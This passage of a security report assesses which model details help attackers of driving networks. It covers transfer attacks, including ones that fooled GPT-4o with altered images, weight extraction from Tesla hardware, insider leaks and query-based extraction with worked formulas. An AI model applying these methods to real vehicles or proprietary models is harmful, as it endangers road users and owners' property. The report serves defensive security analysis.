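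All these victim models are small image classifiers, not driving models. The attacker also had the right training data, which the radio signal does not reveal.

### Inferring the architecture from a model's answers

An attacker may be able to learn a model's architecture family from its answers, without a radio receiver. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) describes a "metamodel", a classifier that predicts a network's attributes from its answers. Oh and colleagues built 11,282 recognisers of handwritten digits that differed in 12 attributes, including the number of layers, the filter size, the training algorithm and the share of the data used. They sent each one the same 100 images and trained the metamodel on the answers.

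The metamodel was right 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for guessing. With specially designed images, it was right 80.1% of the time. From ordinary images, it detected whether a network used max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small region, 94.9% of the time. It picked the right training algorithm out of three 71.8% of the time, so training settings leak as well. These results required the full list of class probabilities. When the digit recognisers returned only their top answer to ordinary images, accuracy fell to 39.5%, barely better than guessing.

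The team then turned to 19 public classifiers of ordinary photographs, from five families. One hundred queries identified the family 90.4% of the time. To find out what that was worth, they attacked the classifiers with four levels of knowledge:

| What the attacker knows | Share of images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the attack targets several families at once | 82.2% |
| The family, as inferred by the metamodel | 85.7% |
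| The true family | 86.2% |
| The exact model, weights included | 100% |

Knowing the family added 4 points, and knowing the exact model added almost 14 more. All four rates overstate the attacks' effect because the classifiers already misread roughly 30% of the unaltered images, but the order is clear. The gain from knowing the family is much smaller than the roughly 20 points in ModelSpy, probably because Oh and colleagues' uninformed attacker combined several families instead of choosing one.

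Later work has mostly improved how architectures are recovered and has less often measured how much this helps attackers. *AIRAVATA* (Duddu and Rao, 2019) links each extraction method to the attributes it reveals and calculates how much an attacker knows after combining several methods. This is useful for comparing leaks, but it measures what attackers learn rather than how well their attacks fool models. By such a measure, learning that a ResNet has 101 layers instead of 34 counts as progress, although it would have added at most 4 points to the success of attacks on ModelSpy's ResNet-101 victims.

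### Many public models instead of one stolen design

An attacker who does not know the architecture can cover many possibilities at once. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, collected 64 public image classifiers and tried to make seven other models, with architectures outside the collection, see an object of the attacker's choice. They found that

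attack success rate = α log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates, α depends on the target's architecture, and C depends on other conditions such as the chosen object. Each doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of points until the rate approaches its ceiling.

Simply averaging the surrogates' gradients does not work well with so many models, because the gradients point in different directions and cancel out. The team instead used an optimisation method that searches for alterations in directions the models agree on. As the ensemble grew, the alterations looked more like the chosen object, which fits the idea that they exploit features many networks share.

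The same approach worked on commercial systems whose architecture is secret. The team used 12 public image encoders as surrogates. With changes of up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) mentioned the attacker's object in 52% to 99% of cases, depending on the object. With changes of up to 8 levels, it did so in 22% to 58% of cases.

Large ensembles are also starting to need less computing time and memory. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) presents an attack that uses only some of its surrogates at each step. Using two of four at a time, the attack averaged 44.4% success against eight targets, compared with 45.2% using all four, and took about 40% less computing time and memory. The full four-model attack succeeded on 78% to 79% of images against two convolutional networks but on only 30% to 34% against two transformers, so a small ensemble can still do poorly against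 some architectures.

Attackers can also make attacks built on a single surrogate model succeed more often. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026), extra optimisation raised the average success rate across ten victim models from 21.2% to 35.3%, while running time grew from 1.96 to 2.91 seconds.

These results weaken the case for hiding a standard architecture. They apply less clearly to steering models, because the 2020 study used one surrogate at a time and far fewer steering models than classifiers are public.

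### Training data

Most of these experiments gave the attacker the target's training data. Maia's and Xiao's surrogates were trained on the same image sets as their targets. Liu and colleagues' 64 classifiers and the seven they attacked were all trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection. An ensemble may therefore make up for not knowing the architecture more easily than for not knowing the data, and a carmaker's driving footage is usually private. The attack on GPT-4o suggests that attackers don't always need the target's training data, since the attackers in that case did not have OpenAI's.

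*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) varied the training data and the architecture separately. The researchers collected photographs for three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, once through Google and once through Bing. They trained 72 models with three architectures. For each task, they used seven optimisation-based attacks to alter images using one model, the surrogate, and tested the results on all the models. The attacks worked better whenever the surrogate and the target had the same architecture, even if the surrogate was trained on photographs from the other search engine. Most attacks nearly failed when the architectures differed.

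The experiment probably understates the value of the data, because Google and Bing return similar pictures of cats. It may also overstate the value of the architecture, because the researchers fine-tuned existing networks, and two models with the same architecture probably started from the same public weights. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work had overlooked attackers' knowledge of the pre-trained model. They sort what an attacker may know into the training data, the form of the outputs, the architecture and any pre-trained model. If a carmaker fine-tunes an open driving model such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, attackers may also be able to start from its public weights.

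Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested attacks on five detectors of faked faces, all trained on the same image collection. The strongest attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on the detector used to prepare it and 89.8% on other detectors, so changing the architecture lowered its success rate by only about 10 points when the training data stayed the same. The rate was 65% to 67% on images from a second collection, but those images were used only for testing, so this drop does not measure the effect of different training data. The experiment therefore did not test the paper's conclusion that attackers do not need the defender's data.

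*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) provides a sharper, though indirect, measurement. The study attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with adversarial examples made on ten surrogate models of various architectures. The attack always succeeded against a target that averaged the outputs of seven networks, each trained on all the training data. When each network was instead trained on a different seventh of the data, the target classified 63% of the attacked images correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 96% to 86%. Some of the protection probably comes from the diversity of the seven networks rather than from the mismatch between their data and the attacker's.

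### Image resizing and other preprocessing

Before an image reaches the network, software usually resizes or crops it and may compress it. An attack that ignores these steps can lose most of its effect, even if the attacker has the right weights. *MissClick* (2026) reports this for models that output click coordinates from a screenshot. Because they output coordinates, these models are closer to steering models than classifiers are. The attack made one of them miss 75% of the time. JPEG compression or slight blurring cut that to below 21%, but also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images by 3 to 5 points.

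Transfer attacks have the same weakness. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that many earlier tests had fed adversarial images straight into the target network, and that restoring the target's own resizing and cropping weakened the attacks.

Hiding the preprocessing gives limited protection, though, because an attacker can plan for several possibilities. For face recognition, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) shows that including likely preprocessing steps when preparing an attack improved transfer for every attack tested. Liu and colleagues also had higher success rates with larger ensembles when the target compressed its images. The MissClick researchers warn that their figures apply only to an attacker who did not plan for the compression.

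Exact knowledge matters most when the resizing step is the weak point. Some resizing software keeps a few of the original pixels and ignores the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can alter only those, so the network receives a different picture from the one a person sees. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) rates such attacks as nearly 100% effective against vulnerable software, whatever network receives the image. Two popular libraries were vulnerable by default at the time. The remedy is to blend neighbouring pixels while shrinking the image, which reduces accuracy only slightly and does not depend on secrecy.

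For cars, knowing the exact resizing method is most useful to an attacker who already controls the camera feed. It probably matters less to someone who prints a patch, because they cannot choose which camera pixels the patch will cover, and the patch has to work at many distances and therefore at many sizes.

### Training recipe and run-time thresholds

The training recipe can change how easily attacks transfer to a model, but knowing it seems to help an attacker little. Zimmer and Karame varied the target's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under their transfer attack from 0% to 48%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95% to 83%. The lower rate produces a less smooth model, whose gradients change more abruptly between similar images and are less similar to those of a smooth surrogate. It also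 reduced accuracy under an attack that queries the model directly, from 26% to 13%.

All ten surrogates used default training settings, so the experiment does not show whether an attacker would do better by copying the low learning rate. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) gives some reason to doubt that they would. In its tests, surrogates trained to be especially smooth did best, even compared with others that shared the target's training method. If that holds for driving models, the owner can benefit from unusual training settings without having to hide them.

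Run-time thresholds have received the least attention, and none of Oliynyk and colleagues' four categories covers them. Suppose a detector reports a stop sign when its confidence reaches a threshold τ, and a sticker lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.4. The detector misses the sign if τ is 0.5 but still reports it if τ is 0.3. An attacker who does not know τ can aim for a much lower confidence, but this requires a larger or more conspicuous sticker. An attacker with a car of the same model can also check whether the sign appears on the dashboard.

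Whether Wong and colleagues' steering attack on TCP worked depended on a GPS rule, a setting outside the network. This is the closest measurement of which details matter, but the attacker had the same knowledge with the rule on and off, so the test does not show how much learning such a setting would help an attacker.

### A provisional ranking

The weights help an attacker most. In Oh and colleagues' study, having them raised the attack's success rate from 86% to 100%. They usually reveal the architecture too, because the layers determine the sizes of the stored weight tables.

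The architecture family is the second most useful detail for an attacker who has only one surrogate. It helps most when the design is unusual, as the ViT was among ModelSpy's victims, and least when public models resemble the target. The exact number of layers adds little once the attacker knows the family.

Training data probably ranks third, but this is uncertain because experiments have rarely withheld it from the attacker completely, and private driving footage may differ from public footage far more than Google's images differ from Bing's. Preprocessing ranks fourth for most attackers, because they can prepare for several versions of it, but it may matter more than the architecture to an attacker with malware in the camera feed. The training recipe ranks last, and thresholds cannot yet be ranked.

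Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers. If steering models differ from one another as much as the 2020 study suggested, knowing the weights rather than other details may help an attacker even more with steering models than with classifiers.

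## Can the model be read out of the car or leaked by insiders?

Every car carries a copy of the model's weights, the detail that helps an attacker most, and its owner can work on the hardware without the maker noticing. While the car is off, the model is kept in a storage chip, often encrypted. When the car starts, its computer decrypts the model, so the computer must hold the key or be able to fetch it. While the car drives, the weights stay in memory, where the accelerator, the part of the processor built to run neural networks fast, reads them repeatedly. Encrypting the stored file protects the model only if the key and the copy in memory are also safe.

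An attacker who succeeds gets the exact weights, and if the maker ships the same networks to a whole fleet, one car is enough.

### Tesla's Autopilot computer

In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob, doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin, showed that they could take over the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They used fault injection, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip to cause an error. If the error occurs while the chip is checking whether software comes from the manufacturer, the chip may accept software it should reject.

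The students gained root access, meaning administrator rights over the system. According to the abstract of their talk, Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), this let them extract arbitrary code, user data and cryptographic keys, including the unique key that identifies each computer to Tesla's servers. SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* reports that the user data included a video with GPS coordinates that a previous owner had deleted.

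All this required having the computer on a bench, so nobody can do it to a passing car. But someone who only wants to copy the model can use a circuit board from a scrapped car, and these are cheap and easy to find. The students bought theirs from a local scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*, which relays an interview in Der Spiegel, puts the cost of the tools at about 600 euros and adds that the students could not have got in through the software.

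The abstract does not list the neural networks among what the students extracted. *Glitching AP4*, a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues on the next generation of the computer, explains why root access may not be enough to get the networks. The car downloads encrypted weights from Tesla, and a separate processor on the chip unlocks the key. The chip decrypts the weights only inside memory reserved for the accelerator, and the decrypted weights never leave that memory.

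Kühnapfel and colleagues nevertheless list the weight encryption key as extractable. Someone with that key and the encrypted files could in principle decrypt the networks elsewhere. They conclude that the attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights", but they do not report copying a network. They believe the chip's own root key is safe, and that the period in which outsiders can analyse these computers is ending.

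When Halfacree reported on the first talk in *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*, Tesla had not responded publicly. Earlier in 2023 the same group had broken into the car's entertainment computer and temporarily switched on features that owners normally pay for. Owners therefore have a reason to attack their own cars even if they don't care about neural networks.

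### Keen Lab's break-in of 2019

Root access can also help an attacker who never copies the weights. Tencent Keen Security Lab, a security research group at the Chinese company Tencent, found a way to get root access to Tesla's Autopilot computer remotely, and Tesla fixed the flaw after the lab reported it. For *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), the lab then studied the software of a Model S, whose system image was not encrypted, and prepared adversarial examples against two functions that rely on cameras, the automatic wipers and lane recognition.

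They learned a good deal about the model but used only part of it:

| Detail | What Keen Lab found | How it used the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A layout file for the rain network, and one large network that did most other vision tasks | Treated the networks as black boxes |
| Weights | Tesla had converted the calculations to 8-bit integers, and some layers existed only as compiled code for the graphics chip | Did not use them |
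| Preprocessing | The software cut some lines from each image and compressed its brightness range | Inserted its own images at this stage |
| Outputs | A rain score from 0 to 1, and a map of where lane lines probably were | Scored each attempt |

The break-in helped mainly because it let the team put any image into the networks and read the exact result. Each attempt took at least a second, which was too slow for the standard black-box methods, which estimate gradients from many queries or train a surrogate. The team instead started with 50 random patterns, then repeatedly had the car score each one and shifted them all towards the best results so far. In one example the rain score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the altered image looked almost the same as the original.

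Nobody can alter individual pixels from outside a car, so the team next showed patterns on a television screen in view of the car's camera, again using the car's own score to guide the search. The final pattern started the wipers on a dry windscreen. Without root access, the researchers would have seen only whether the wipers moved, which is very little information to guide a search.

The markings needed to hide a lane line from the car's lane recognition were so conspicuous that the team thought a driver would notice them. Making it detect a false lane was easier, and small stickers on the road at an intersection led the car into the oncoming lane while it was steering itself. Wang and colleagues later found that with traffic signs, too, making a false one appear was easier than hiding a real one.

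Neither attack requires root access to the target car. The researchers needed it only on their own car, while they prepared the attack. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Calls Hackers' Findings of Tesla Autopilot Flaws Solid Work* (2019) reports Tesla's response that it had fixed the flaw that let the lab control the steering remotely and did not consider the others a real-world concern.

The case gives little support to hiding the architecture, since the team had at least part of it and did not use it. It better supports keeping outsiders from running the model, because an attacker who can query the model in a car can use those queries in place of a copy of the weights.

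### Models on phones

Anyone can download phone apps, so researchers can count how often developers protect the models in them. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected about 210,000 Android apps published since 2020 for *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), their review of research on extracting models from devices. The apps contained 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. A tool that unpacks apps recovered 48.81% of all the models, and 33.83% of the distinct ones, in unprotected form. The percentage is higher for all models because developers reuse unprotected models in more apps than protected ones. The share of unprotected models rose over the four years.

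Nayan and colleagues suggest that few developers use protection because most tools work only with one vendor's products. Research prototypes focus on TensorFlow, a Google software library that accounted for only about 7% of the models in the sample.

These percentages probably do not carry over to cars, because a carmaker has more to lose than a typical app developer, and Tesla does encrypt its weights. But on any computer, a model must at some point be in readable form for the software to use it, and device attacks exploit this. An earlier tool, ModelXtractor, did so by copying phone models out of memory, even ones their developers had encrypted three times.

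Nayan and colleagues tried ModelXtractor on ten encrypted models but recovered none of them completely. Some apps would not run with the tool attached. Others never started the model because they first required a local phone number or bank account.

The team then checked how much of the published research works outside the laboratory. Two graduate students had up to a week to reproduce each project that had released its code.

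| | Projects reviewed | Code available | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 25 | 10 | 8 |
| Defences | 25 | 18 | 16 |

Methods whose results could be reproduced did not always work on models from real apps. The DeepSniffer attack worked on its inventors' data but failed on the team's own models because their log files did not match. Another attack, ML-Doctor, could not load any of the eight real models in the right format. ShadowNet, a defence that keeps part of the model in a protected area of the processor, worked on the models in its original paper, but the team could not apply it to the models it had collected.

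Published success rates therefore probably overstate what attackers and defenders can do with off-the-shelf research code. But many of the failures came from outdated software and incompatible formats, which a well-funded competitor could fix.

### AI-assisted reverse engineering

A stolen model file may still be hard to use. The thief has to work out which numbers belong to which layer, how the software prepares each image and what the outputs mean. The program that runs the model contains this information, but it ships as machine code. Working out what a program does from its machine code is called reverse engineering.

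Keen Lab reconstructed Tesla's design largely by hand and would not guarantee that the result matched the original. The program it studied no longer contained most of its original names, and in an older version one of its data structures took up nearly 900 MB. Some developers rely on this difficulty for protection. Nayan and colleagues describe tools that turn a model into C++ code or remove all readable text from its file.

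AI is making this work faster. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from closed-source programs whose developers had removed the symbol names. When researchers gave the model both the reconstruction and the original program and asked it to look for security flaws, it found some in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including flaws in phone firmware that gave root access. Anthropic warns that defences that work mainly by slowing attackers down may become much weaker against attackers with such models.

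In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human experts on two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. Nine language models used the same professional analysis software as the humans, and the team scored each result out of seven. The human figures are averages for the ten best performers on each program.

| | First program | Second program | Average time |
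|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 | 75 and 47 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 10.5 and 11 minutes for the three models together |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | |

None of the other six models matched the best humans on both programs, and two of them scored zero in every run on the first program. Kimi K3's weights are public, so an attacker with enough hardware can run it without any company monitoring its use.

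Doria and colleagues also gave the models the original source code instead of the version reconstructed by the analysis software. With the source code, the three strongest models read less of the program but understood it no better. Withholding the source code therefore did little to hide what the program did from these models, at least for small programs. But they already had almost full marks, so they had little room to improve. The source code had also been public, and the models may have seen it in training.

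Program size is still an obstacle. The strongest models jumped around the program, read large parts of it and rarely went back, which works only if everything fits in the model's working memory. The team measured 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the type of program, were too big for a memory of a million tokens, the units of text a language model reads. Driving software is probably at the larger end, so a model would have to choose what to read.

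*SoK*, a separate review by Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), used 45,000 samples to test how well language models recover source code. The methods did worse on Thumb-2, a compact instruction set common in small controllers, and on code that the compiler had heavily optimised for speed. They did much worse on languages other than C, which may help carmakers, since Keen Lab's findings indicate that Tesla's vision program was written in C++. Removing names from a program, a routine way to obscure it, mainly made the recovered code harder to read.

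Kohli and colleagues warn that recovered code can look correct but behave differently from the original. Someone copying a driving model would notice a loss of fidelity if, for example, the copy adjusted image brightness slightly wrongly.

The compiled layers that Keen Lab could not read are also less of an obstacle now. PtxDec, a method published in 2025 and listed by Kohli and colleagues, rebuilds source code from PTX, an intermediate form of code for NVIDIA's graphics chips. The layers in Tesla's software were compiled one stage further, so PtxDec would not necessarily have worked on them.

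A program that is hard to read can therefore delay someone who wants a model's layer list, preprocessing and thresholds, but developers should expect the delay to shrink. Reading the program does not reveal a key that the chip never exposes to software, but AI could help an attacker get around the key by finding a flaw elsewhere in the system, as it did with phones.

### Employees who take files

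An employee can copy even the things that never ship with a car, without having to break into anything.

Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao, a former Autopilot engineer, in a US federal court in 2019, alleging that he had copied more than 300,000 files of Autopilot source code before joining XPENG. Cao admitted uploading source code to a personal cloud account but denied stealing trade secrets. The two settled in 2021, and Cao paid Tesla an undisclosed sum.

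Two other cases led to criminal convictions. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, pleaded guilty in 2020 to taking an internal progress report and received an 18-month sentence. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Waymo had already settled its lawsuit against Uber, Levandowski's next employer, for Uber shares worth about $245 million. Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer who had planned to join XPENG, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets from Apple's car project, including a circuit-board design.

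The files at the centre of these cases were source code, a progress report and a hardware design, rather than trained weights. Source code can still reveal a lot, since it may define the layers, preprocessing, thresholds and training procedure in readable form. But it goes out of date. A copy of Tesla's code from 2018 would reveal little about its current cars, because Tesla has since switched to a single network. Court cases cover only the leaks that companies discover and choose to pursue.

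Prosecution and sanctions cannot take back what a competitor has already learned from a leak, and a case can remain unresolved for a long time. In an example from outside the car industry, a jury in 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. In August a federal judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

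### What companies publish themselves

Companies also disclose details to attract customers, staff and investors, as Waymo and Tesla's AI chief did when they described their driving models. In April 2019, Tesla presented the design of its new driving chip at an event for investors. A company that patents a network layout gains legal protection but gives up secrecy, because the application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it.

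Outsiders can combine these details with other public information. Keen Lab used a manufacturer's datasheet for a similar camera sensor to work out why Tesla's software cut lines from each image, and pointed readers to a hobbyist's online posts about the computer's hardware.

Someone preparing adversarial examples may get most of the useful information from a talk that names the architecture family. The remaining details, such as layer sizes and training settings, matter more to a competitor who wants to build an equally good model.

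## How can a model be copied from its inputs and outputs alone?

An attacker who can run a model may be able to copy it without reading its weights. Tesla's newer Autopilot computer keeps the decrypted weights in protected memory, but someone with root access might still be able to feed images to the network and record its outputs, as Keen Lab did with an older car. The outputs depend on the weights, so with enough well-chosen inputs an attacker can work out the weights, or at least train an imitation.

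### Solving for the weights

The simplest method treats each of the model's answers as an equation. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used it in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* on the kind of model that cloud companies host for customers, who send inputs over the internet and pay for each answer.

A linear model with d weights and a bias has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 answers are enough to find them all. Take a toy lane-keeping model that computes a steering command y as

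y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

where x₁ is the car's distance from the lane centre in metres and x₂ is its angle to the lane in radians. Here d = 2, and the attacker needs three queries:

| Query | x₁ | x₂ | Answer y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.33 |

Queries 1 and 2 differ only in x₁, so 0.5w₁ = −0.41 + 0.26 = −0.15 and w₁ = −0.30. Queries 1 and 3 differ only in x₂, so 0.1w₂ = −0.41 + 0.33 = −0.08 and w₂ = −0.80. Substituting both weights into query 1 gives b = −0.41 + 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.05. The attacker can now predict the steering for any position of the car. If the three inputs had been on one straight line, the third output would have added no information.

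Logistic regression, a simple classifier for two classes, converts the same kind of sum, y, into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−y)). The attacker recovers the sum with y = ln(p/(1 − p)) and proceeds as before. Tramèr's team extracted all its two-class models this way, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies' probabilities matched the originals to within a billionth.

Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations are not linear and no formula solves them. The team used gradient descent, which can settle on a solution that is close but wrong. Its test network had 2,225 parameters, with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and returned probabilities for five classes. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of test inputs. With 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, it agreed on 99.96%.

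Size alone does not prevent a model from being copied. The team also recovered a face-recognition model with 412,160 parameters from 41,216 queries, with errors of around 0.001 in the probabilities. But that model had a single layer and returned 40 probabilities per query, whereas a deep driving network has many layers and may return only one number.

### Training a surrogate on the answers

If an approximate copy will do, the attacker can skip the equations and train a surrogate model on the target's answers. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, describe the procedure as a loop:

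1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as photographs of road signs.
2. Send them to the target and record its answers.
3. Choose an architecture and training settings for the surrogate, and train it on the recorded pairs.
4. Use the surrogate to design new inputs, send those to the target and train again on the larger set.
5. Repeat step 4 until the query budget runs out.

An early version of step 4, by Papernot and colleagues, shifts every pixel of each image by a tenth of the brightness range, in the direction that increases the surrogate's error. The FGSM attack uses the same calculation, but here the purpose is to find informative queries. The number of images doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues relates this to active learning, in which a developer labels only the examples that will improve a model most. Attackers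 use the same idea to make fewer queries, and the target model provides the labels.

The best architecture for a copy depends on the attacker's aim. Juuti's team found that adversarial examples transferred better when the copy had the target's architecture, while a more complex network could give a more accurate copy. Labels alone were enough to train an accurate copy, but probabilities improved transfer. Keeping the architecture secret therefore does little to hinder a competitor who wants an accurate copy, and more to hinder a saboteur who wants adversarial examples that transfer.

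Training settings also matter, but the attacker does not need to know the target's settings. The team tuned the surrogate's learning rate and training time by cross-validation, training on part of the recorded answers and checking the result on the rest. With this tuning and new ways of generating inputs, the team's attacks beat earlier ones on two image datasets, by 29 to 44 percentage points in transfer and by up to 46 points in accuracy.

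More queries bring the copy closer to the original, but training never makes the two identical. Jagielski and colleagues traced this limit to randomness in training, and found that even tiny variations in a graphics chip's arithmetic are enough to make two runs produce different networks. Training on the original's answers was still an effective way to steal a model. An attacker cut their own model's error rate by 10% with the help of answers from a model that had several million parameters and had learned from a billion images.

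A copy can be as accurate as the original model and still be a poor copy. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier and its copy are each right on 90% of images. They agree on every image if they make the same mistakes, but on only 80% if they never fail on the same image. In the second case, the copy is a poor guide to the original's weaknesses.

Published results on copying models are hard to compare. In a 2025 study, Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. They sorted the 47 by what the attacker knew and could do, and found only a small fraction could be compared with one another. Few papers defined their attacker explicitly, and some of those tested a different attacker from the one they defined. Many reported only some of the three usual measures, which are accuracy, fidelity and the transfer of adversarial examples.

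The attackers' starting points also differed. Some had images from the same source as the target's training data, others had unrelated photographs, and others generated all their inputs artificially. Query budgets ranged from under 10,000 to more than a million. An attack with 95% fidelity is therefore not necessarily better than one with 85%, which may have had much less data or a much smaller query budget. A quarter of the combinations of knowledge and budget appeared in only one or two papers, and some in none. According to the study, research outside image classification, including in driving, is too scattered to support general conclusions.

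### Finding where a network bends

Cryptanalytic extraction recovers a network's actual weights, up to changes that do not affect its behaviour. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) gave it this name in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, where they argued that extracting a model resembles attacking a cipher with chosen messages.

A ReLU neuron outputs zero until its input turns positive, so a network of ReLU neurons is piecewise linear. As the network's input moves, its output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, and then the rate changes abruptly. An input at which exactly one neuron switches is called a critical point.

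*A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes how an attacker can find a bend by running a binary search along a random line through the input space. If a stretch of the line has no bend, the output at its midpoint equals the average of the outputs at its two ends. If the two values differ, the stretch contains a bend, and the attacker halves it and tests again.

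The attacker then measures how sharp the bend is in different directions. Let f be the network's output, x a critical point and δ a tiny step away from it. Near x, everything except the switching neuron behaves linearly and cancels out of the sum below, leaving

f(x+δ) + f(x−δ) − 2f(x) = c |w · δ|,

where w holds the neuron's weights and c measures how strongly later layers pass on its output. Suppose w = (3, −4) and c = 2. A step of 0.01 in the first input gives 0.06, and a step of 0.01 in the second gives 0.08, so the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. A step of 0.01 in both gives 0.02. It would have given 0.14 if the weights had the same sign, so they have opposite signs.

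The attacker now knows w up to a common factor and an overall sign. The factor does not matter, because the neuron's outgoing weights can make up for it. The attacker has to work out the sign separately, because a neuron with weights (3, −4) switches on for the opposite side of the bend from one with weights (−3, 4). The bias follows from w · x + b = 0 at the critical point.

After recovering one layer, the attacker can calculate what it feeds into the next and repeat the process there. Deeper layers take more work. According to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), switched-off neurons hide some of the weights behind them, so the attacker must combine several critical points for each neuron. To do this, they first have to find out which points belong to the same neuron.

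Carlini's team recovered a digit recogniser with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. For any input, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. The time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with network size until *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a polynomial-time method.

### What the 2026 attacks no longer need

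Early attacks required the network's precise numerical outputs, and those on convolutional networks, the usual type for images, also required knowing its architecture. Work published in 2026 removed both requirements for small networks.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs only the name of the winning class. That answer changes at the boundary between two classes, which consists of flat pieces that meet wherever a neuron switches. The attacker looks for inputs on the boundary where these pieces meet. An earlier label-only attack relied on the same idea, but took 847 hours to sort 2,000 of these points by neuron. The new method takes about a minute.

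Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, recover the architecture as well. For a fully connected network, the unknown part is little more than a list of layer widths, which earlier methods could already find. A convolutional network has more to discover, but its weights leave a visible pattern. Each neuron looks at one small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else:

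- The size of the patch gives the filter size.
- The smallest distance between two patches gives the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step.
- Patches cut off at the image's edge reveal padding, a border of zeros that some networks add.
- The number of distinct weight patterns gives the number of filters.

Pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values, also leave traces. Max pooling keeps the largest value, so it adds another kind of bend where two values tie for largest. Average pooling makes blocks of recovered weights equal.

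Liu's team recovered the architecture exactly in every test, with either kind of output. On the smallest network, recovering the architecture took about 214,000 of the attack's 1.5 million queries and 17 of its 159 seconds. The attack needed those queries anyway to recover the weights, so an attacker who extracts the weights this way also gets the architecture with almost no extra work.

The networks are small, however:

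| Attack | Network | Attacker sees | Recovered | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Fully connected, 100,000 parameters | Precise outputs | Everything | 3 million | Under 1 hour |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues | Two convolutional layers and a small fully connected part | Precise outputs, architecture unknown | Architecture and weights | 1.5 million | 159 seconds |
| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5, a classic digit recogniser | Labels | Both convolutional layers, about 2,600 parameters | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours |
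| Chen and colleagues | Fully connected, four hidden layers of 64 neurons, about 17,000 parameters | Labels | Two layers and 26 of the 64 neurons in the third, without signs | 4.9 billion for the third layer | 6.6 hours for the third layer |

Chen's team also tried the attack on a larger network that takes 32 by 32 pixel colour images. The team recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second, but it used the network's own gradients to find the points, which a real attacker would not have.

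NVIDIA's DAVE-2 has about 250,000 parameters, two and a half times as many as the network that Carlini's team extracted. It also has the layout that Liu's team assumes, with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. But DAVE-2 has five convolutional layers, while the most varied network in Liu's tests had three, with one, two and three filters. The model in Tesla's version 15 has 10 billion parameters, far more than any network in the table.

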